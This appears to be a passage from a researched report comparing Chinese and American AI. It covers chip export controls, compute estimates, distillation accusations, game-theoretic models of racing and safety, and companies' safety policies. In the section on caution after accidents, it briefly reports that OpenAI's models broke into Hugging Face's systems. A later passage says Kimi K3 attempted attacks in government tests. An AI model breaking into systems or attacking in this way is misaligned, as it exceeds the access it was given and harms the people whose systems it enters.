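Appearance affects these votes even more than it affects votes on answers. A voter can see at once whether a drawing of a heart is attractive, but few people will check that its valves are labeled correctly. Text-to-video contests use no reference photograph, so the votes don't measure Seedance 2.0's tendency to drift from a picture the user supplied.

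### What would change these conclusions

The Chinese advantage in documents is the least secure, because it rests on the developers' own runs of OmniDocBench, which mixes Chinese and English pages. Publishing separate scores for each language would be an easy first check. A better check would be an independent test of Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 on the same Chinese contracts, forms and receipts. If Gemini 4 transcribed the documents as accurately as the Chinese models, the advantage would be gone.

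China's lead in video would be over if an American model stayed first for several months on both Arena's text-to-video and image-to-video leaderboards. One strong release wouldn't be enough, since new video models appear every few weeks.

The OSWorld 2.0 team could test K3.1 Pro and the newest American models on long screen tasks, using the same version of the benchmark and the same number of steps. A difference of only a few points would mean that the large gap seen in the spring has closed. If K3.1 Pro scored well below the 58.3% that Moonshot reported for its predecessor, K3, then K3's apparent catch-up in July probably came from Moonshot's test settings.

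## How much do chip limits and distillation explain?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones, a figure ChinaTalk uses in its own analysis. Yet Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind. Some American officials attribute the small lag mainly to distillation, in which Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and so benefit from the computing used to build them. The chip shortage explains much of the lag. Distillation probably helps explain why the lag isn't longer, but how much is uncertain.

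### What Chinese companies may buy and rent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives 15,832. Analysts also measure computing power in H100s.

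Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable chips, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The exporter must show that the sale doesn't come at the expense of American buyers, the Chinese customer must have procedures for complying with the controls, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, while Nvidia's B200 has a much higher TPP of about 36,000.

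Until November 2026, US rules seemed to let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad from advanced chips they could not buy. A 2023 rule barred the export of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. IFP estimates that China gets computing power equivalent to a million H100s from foreign clouds this year, out of a total of 4.6 million.

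A new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chip sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or 758 H100s. The seller must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese use. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, and makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips designed by Chinese companies.

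DeepSeek's pre-training run for the larger V4 model, at about 10²⁵ FLOP, gives a sense of the threshold:

time = 10²⁵ / (758 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.7 million seconds ≈ 77 days

Chips reach only a fraction of their peak speed in real training, so the run would take many months. The threshold allows enough computing for experiments and for serving customers, but not for training a frontier model quickly.

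The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and its legal basis looks shaky. BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although it had earlier lobbied Congress for the power to restrict such rentals. BIS notes in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

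### How short of chips China is

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI worked this out from satellite images. It counted and measured the cooling equipment, estimated how much heat the equipment could remove and therefore how much electricity the chips could use, and then inferred which chips the site has from Huawei's sales. The cooling on the site's four AI buildings suggests 286 megawatts. The electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by enough to close a fourteenfold gap. Still, this gap is between two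 sites and may not match the gap between the two countries.

Huawei can't make enough chips, which is a bigger problem than electricity. Electricity is not the limit at Horinger. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as Chinese chips, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would have about 40% of the computing power. Huawei's chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still reach only about 11%. Faulty chips add to the shortage. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip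 market in two* cites estimates from the Center for a New American Security that 26% of the chips made by SMIC, China's main chip foundry, work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC on a comparable process.

Estimates of China's total are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculated that the country's AI work needs about 558,000 H100s. It then divided by 20%, the assumed share of all chips in use at any time, to get a total of 2.8 million. That nearly matched a colleague's separate count of chip supplies. But the author considers any share from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million, and acknowledges that the close match may be partly luck.

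A Chinese company can still do one large training run despite the chip shortage. At peak speed, Horinger could do the 10²⁵ operations of DeepSeek's run in about 17 hours. The shortage matters more for other work that needs chips, such as failed experiments, reinforcement learning and serving millions of users. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

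The most direct sign that the controls are working is a Reuters report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that Zhipu has delayed its model releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Bloomberg reported that the region's data centres now have unused capacity, which would make sense if Chinese customers had been filling them. But the evidence covers one company over a few weeks, and other problems can also delay a release, as worry about hacking did with GLM-5.3's weights.

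### Why images and video need so much computing

Emu3.5's 63 million training videos average 390 seconds, and BAAI kept about one frame every four seconds. If every frame became 1,024 codes, the total is:

tokens = 63,000,000 × (390 / 4) × 1,024 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹²

That is about twice as many tokens as the text in the same training data. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through these frames takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model the size of Emu3.5, which has 34 billion parameters. Training on every frame at 24 frames a second would take 96 times as much, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly six times Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. Developers therefore skip most frames or compress several into one.

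Generating video also takes a lot of computing power. When a language model writes a 500-token answer, each new token passes through the network about once. The five-second Seedance clip described earlier has 50,220 tokens, and all of them pass through the network at every denoising step. With ten steps, as in the faster version of Kling-Omni, that makes about 500,000 passes, a thousand times as many as for the text answer. The difference in computation is smaller if the video model has fewer active parameters. But even OpenAI, which has far more chips than any Chinese laboratory, found Sora too expensive.

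### Getting by with Huawei chips and less computing

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The company has also been moving its software from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's.

Serving a model is easier for weaker chips than training one. The chip reads the model's active parameters from memory for each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's Rubin R200 reads about 20 terabytes a second and Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads 4, a fivefold gap, while the gap in arithmetic speed is more than fifteenfold. Models with few active parameters also read less from memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Flash reads about 13 gigabytes for each token, compared with 284 if all its parameters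 were active.

Training is harder because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It also predicted that they could train on Chinese chips at extra cost. That has mostly held up. The main exception is Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

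Chinese developers have also found ways to use less computation. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, saves memory by compressing the record of earlier tokens that a model consults as it writes. But efficiency can't easily close a sixteenfold gap, because American laboratories read the same papers and adopt their methods. ChinaTalk also cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find such methods faster than those that can run many more experiments.

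### What a model can learn from another model's outputs

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns. For the tortoise caption, a teacher might give "tortoise" 80%, "turtle" 15% and everything else 5%. The student would learn the right word and that "turtle" is a near miss. A company can do this with its own models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that paying customers of another company's model don't get the probabilities needed for this. They train on the finished text instead.

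A model can still learn a lot from another model's finished text. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This kind of training is also cheap. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and reuse it many times (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

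A model distilled from another doesn't get that model's parameters, its design or the system that trained it. The other model's answers also don't replace reinforcement learning, which now uses more than half of the computing at American companies, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce its own attempts, which takes most of the computation. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American company Zyphra, copied examples mainly help a model solve its first few problems, which gives reinforcement learning something to build on. DeepSeek showed with R1 in 2025 that a model can get started without such examples, though less efficiently.

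Developers can distill a multimodal model by training on its answers about pictures, but its vision encoder stays on its owner's servers. Distillation explains little of China's strength in video generation, because Chinese companies lead in that field and accusations of distillation mostly concern reasoning, coding and agents.

### The accusations and the answers

Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned members of Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using the outputs of American models to train its own. Anthropic published figures for three companies later that month and larger figures in September, which Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) summarises.

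| Company accused | Published | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | over 12 million in 14 days of July |

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending some customers' questions to Claude and passing off its answers as their own. Two days before Anthropic's September report, the FBI and two other American agencies said six Chinese companies, including Z.ai, had systematically mined American models since 2024. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions for distillation that amounts to stealing intellectual property.

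Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law. At meetings in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no commitments. In an interview for Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

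The counts come from Anthropic alone, which competes with the companies it accuses and used its February post to argue for chip controls. But there is good independent evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that it had spread from university experiments into industry. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese researchers have themselves shown that Chinese models were distilled from Western ones. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence because any model could have picked that up from the many chatbot answers on the web.

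### How many months distillation is worth

Based on past progress, IFP calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. It puts the actual lag at about six and a half months and estimates that distillation accounts for the difference, partly on the evidence of DeepSeek's R1 experiments. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

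IFP's figures leave nothing for other causes, such as published American research, cheaper training data, Chinese engineering and tuning to benchmarks. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation clearly helps, but that several other factors are at least as important. If there are at least two such factors and their effects add up, distillation accounts for at most about two of the six and a half months. ChinaTalk, by contrast, suspects that following closely behind American companies is worth more than six and a half months in total, because it brings cheaper data and proven methods as well as distillation.

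Interconnects concluded in February that distillation was not crucial to Chinese post-training. It estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to help meaningfully, and called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The September figures weaken that conclusion. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in its earlier total. But volume is a crude measure, and Interconnects notes that examples from a strong teacher sometimes make the student model worse.

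ByteDance offers a partial test of how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang objected that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the frontier. The Information reported a different motive, avoiding trouble with the White House. Whatever the reason, Zhang acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind, even though the company has a lot of money and engineers.

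Anthropic's new defences against distillation provide a bigger test. By the company's own early estimate, they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation is worth six months of progress, Chinese coding models released in 2027 should fall noticeably further behind, but if the sceptics are right, the gap will barely grow. Anthropic doesn't expect the defences to hold indefinitely, so a small effect wouldn't settle the question.

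### Do the controls hold China back or make it independent?

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and that only a shortage of computing power holds them back. Nvidia's Jensen Huang replies that China already has enough chips, since it makes 60% of the world's mainstream ones and can use cheap electricity to run many weak chips linked together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that "mainstream" includes the chips in cars and washing machines, which can't train a frontier model. Horinger also weakens Huang's argument, because linking more chips works only if Huawei can make them.

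Supporters of the controls predicted that Huawei would not catch up with Nvidia, and so far it hasn't. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes too far when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's. A hundredfold increase from anywhere near 4% would take Huawei well past Nvidia's present output. But nobody expects Huawei's production to grow that much, so the claim that it cannot close the gap soon doesn't depend on that figure.

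Opponents of the chip controls predicted that they would push China to build its own chip industry, and this is partly happening. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese chips. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. But IFP expects American-designed chips to still provide about 65% of China's computing power that year.

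It is harder to know whether selling more American chips would slow this push. The Institute for Progress predicted that exporting H200s would add to China's supply and do little to slow its own chip programme. Events in 2026 mostly fit that prediction. The United States reopened sales in January, but by May Huang said that Nvidia had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market, and Beijing kept promoting domestic chips. Opponents of the controls can fairly reply that the earlier restrictions started the push and lifting them later could not undo it. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, but this remains untested because it depends on sales of that size.

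The November rental rule is too new to judge. Before the rule, IFP forecast that foreign clouds would give China computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, nearly three times this year's figure. If the rule works, the actual total should fall far short of that.

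## Does a close race leave less for safety?

The best Chinese models are about six or seven months behind the best American ones, and the leading American companies are often only weeks apart. A developer with a rival that close may skip tests or release a model early to stay ahead. Game theorists have worked out when this should happen, but there is much less evidence on what developers actually do. American companies have weakened some written safety promises because of competition, though it seems they were mostly competing with each other.

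### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

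A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back as long as:

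s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the most safety it can have and still win, which is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60%. The laggard could then win with a safety level just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4). If the leader had chosen 0.6, the laggard would have done better by undercutting it, for a payoff of about 0.4 instead of 0.3.

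This matches the condition in the paper, which omits the steps. The argument finds the highest safety level at which the laggard holds back, but lower levels can also be stable, because a laggard that cuts its own precautions far enough can stop the leader from adding any. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) resolve this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a model in which luck also affects who wins and there is only one equilibrium. As the effect of luck shrinks toward zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the laggard's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e.

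### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu). A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams counts, and with n teams it averages μ/(n + 1). If μ is no larger than e:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the runner-up is usually closer when there are more teams. More teams lower the chance if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

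The paper's most surprising result is about information. These are the chances of disaster that its formulas give for two teams:

| What the teams know | Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 3, e = 1) | Skill matters little, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 15% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when competitors know neither their own position nor their rival's. Compared with knowing only their own position, knowing both doubles the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second.

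Learning a rival's capability lowers safety when the race turns out to be close and raises it when the gap is large. Suppose e = 1 and both teams have a capability of 2. If each team knows only its own capability, it expects to be ahead and takes full precautions. If they find out that they are level, Δ is zero and so is the winner's safety. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.5. Knowing only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75. Once it learns that it is one point ahead, it chooses 1.

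### Published comparisons of countries

Estimates of China's lag are information of this kind. The model expresses the lead as a fraction of the delay that total safety would cause, so if that delay were a year, a six-month lead would be Δ = 0.5. With e = 1, a leader who believed the lag was four months would choose a safety level of 0.33, and one who believed it was eight months would choose 0.67. Serious estimates differ by about that much. Nobody knows how long a delay total safety would cause, so the absolute numbers mean little, but they show how much a leader's choice could depend on which estimate the leader believes.

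A false headline announcing that China has erased the American lead could therefore do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar case from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

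Accurate comparisons on hard tests should make the race between China and the US safer, as long as they keep showing a gap of many months. They probably make the race among American companies more dangerous, because they show that the leaders are nearly level. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams in a close race should keep their knowledge secret, but admit that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder.

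### Luck, and risk from the loser

In the 2013 model a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states racing for a dangerous military technology, replace this with a probability:

P(1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 in k wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and over 99% of the time if m is 50. When m is low, reducing safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so risk generally rises with m.

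Decisiveness (m) also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below that. They expect m to be high when the route to the technology is clear, as it was for the atomic bomb by 1942. It is hard to tell how high m is for AI. More computation has improved models fairly predictably, which suggests a high m, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have done better than expected from their chip supply, which suggests a lower one.

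The 2013 model counts only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for a share of the total, which fits AI well because companies that are behind release models too. In the example with Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. If both counted equally and neither side changed its safety level, overall safety would be 0.3. In equilibrium it would be lower still, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

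They also find that a race is riskier if one side is less concerned about disasters, because the other side responds by cutting its precautions. They suggest that autocracies may be less concerned, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. That is a weak basis for conclusions about Chinese AI companies, whose own safety measures are better evidence.

Their historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they chose the cases to fit. One detail in a note even counts against the model. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the race.

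### Testing the assumptions

**One winner.** Several companies sell leading models at the same time, and a company that is second this month may be first the next. That lowers e, because a company that loses a round loses market share, not everything. But developers and governments that believe there will be only one winner will behave as if e were close to 1. When President Trump presented a safety accord with technology companies in September 2026, he said of the contest with China, "You're going to have a winner and a loser", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

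**Safety as pure cost.** *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers also sell products along the way, and customers may discover that a developer has been careless. Careless developers work s times as fast and take a larger share of a market worth b. Careful ones pay a cost c in each round. With probability p, customers find out and the careless developer earns nothing in that round. With one developer of each kind, their incomes per round are:

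careful: −c + (1 − p) × b/(1 + s) + p × b

careless: (1 − p) × s × b/(1 + s)

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and care costs a tenth of the market, being careful is the better choice once the chance of carelessness being discovered is above one in four. This calculation leaves out the prize for finishing first, which would raise the threshold.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes another benefit of safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is praising his own company's strategy, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

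**A fixed lead.** Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on λ, which is roughly the rate of disasters if both firms keep racing:

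| Rate of disasters | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not endless racing |

Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety knowledge. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs for λ are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, the firms could settle into either pacing or racing, though both would prefer pacing. In one example, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns only 1.5% less than it would by racing. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race. If faster safety research raised g to 0.6 while λ stayed at 0.9, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.8 and endless racing would no longer be stable.

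Pacing is harder when models are hidden, because a firm that can work on a model in secret for months can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

In the example with Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, racing without an agreement gives the leader 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If both agreed to take full precautions, the leader would still win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. Both would gain, but the laggard could then cheat by lowering its safety to just under 0.8 and get almost 0.8. The deal therefore needs a way to check that both sides comply. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact that both sides would keep out of self-interest, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others. When the rewards for being first are high, whether the pact works depends on the size of the gap.

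*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the stable outcomes when players must be either always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe play brings less than a 51.5% risk of losing everything, everyone plays unsafe. Above 92.1%, everyone plays safe. In between, both patterns are stable, so cooperation depends on what players expect each other to do. The experiment's main finding, that falling behind drives unsafe development, suggests that the side that is behind is the greater concern.

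According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have signed an accord promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, it doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and no Chinese company signed it. The outside audits could still help by starting the kind of checking that a stronger deal would need.

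### Spending and staff

The most direct test is whether the share of money, computing power and staff devoted to safety falls when a rival gets closer. Developers don't publish enough data to run this test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives one of the few available figures, reporting that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. It is unclear what the 20% is a share of, and monitoring is only one part of safety work. There is also no earlier figure, or matching figure for a Chinese developer, to compare it with. Quarterly figures from each leading company, using the same definition of safety work, would make the test possible.

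### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies are better evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

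In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, but it still applied the existing one to its Astra model in September, so the clause is probably still in force. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause, and doing so quietly would break its own conditions.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, it would pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made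 no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up a firm promise because of a race it expected. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause when it chooses.

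Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit the change but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, which makes future coordination between companies and governments harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this could matter a great deal, because pacing is stable only if each side expects the other to keep to it. Conditional promises can support cooperation because the threat to resume racing deters a rival from racing. But they work only if each company can see what the others are doing, and a company that wants to race can always find a reason to say that someone else started it.

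### Caution after accidents

OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions later in 2026 don't fit a simple race to the bottom. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought China closer to the frontier than it had been for some time. In August, OpenAI tightened its safeguards. It paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also devoted more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety measures could keep up.

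OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons an incident in which the company's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and early signs that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The 2013 model assumes that a developer knows the risk it is taking from the start, but real developers learn about it from accidents. A frightening accident can raise safety even when rivals are close.

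The companies give up less through these pauses than it might seem. Two weeks after the August announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the stronger safeguards under which the company would release the model. Anthropic's pause covers general release, so by itself it doesn't stop the company from building better models and using them internally.

### American rivals and Chinese rivals

The Δ/e rule can be applied to each rival separately, and the lowest result limits the leader's safety. Suppose again that total safety would delay the leader by a year. An American rival one month behind, with an enmity of 0.25, limits the leader's safety to 0.33. A Chinese rival six months behind, with the maximum enmity of 1, limits it to 0.5. On these numbers the American rival matters more, even though it minds losing only a quarter as much. The e in the rule is the follower's enmity, so the leader's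 own hostility towards China makes no difference unless China is about to overtake it.

The Indian Express names OpenAI, xAI and Google as the competitors putting pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, blames commercial competition for the race to the bottom, but he cites authoritarian states as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. He also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

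Chinese competition could still weaken American safeguards through OpenAI's clause, which covers leading developers in any country. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in government tests, so a stronger Chinese model with similar safeguards might meet the clause's first condition. If Chinese developers were six months behind, OpenAI would have that long to show that its own safeguards work before it had to decide whether to loosen them.

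## What do Chinese developers and regulators do about safety?

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot or an image generator to the public, it has to test what the model produces and register the service with the government. The testers look mainly for illegal, politically sensitive or discriminatory content. They don't have to check whether the model could help someone attack a power company or make a biological weapon, or whether it might act against its operators' wishes. China has so far dealt with those dangers mostly through voluntary standards and pledges, and its developers publish much less about them than the leading American companies do.

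### The early record

In 2021 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, complained that the paper on a Chinese multimodal model, apparently M6, did not discuss bias or ethics, which he called typical of Chinese research organisations. Ding and Xiao found that the papers or announcements for 12 of the 26 projects they reviewed discussed ethics or governance, mostly bias, misuse and the environmental cost of training. The team behind Yuan 1.0, a text model from Inspur, published examples of sexist text the model had produced. The M6-10T team admitted that it could not remove all the hate speech and pornography from its data.

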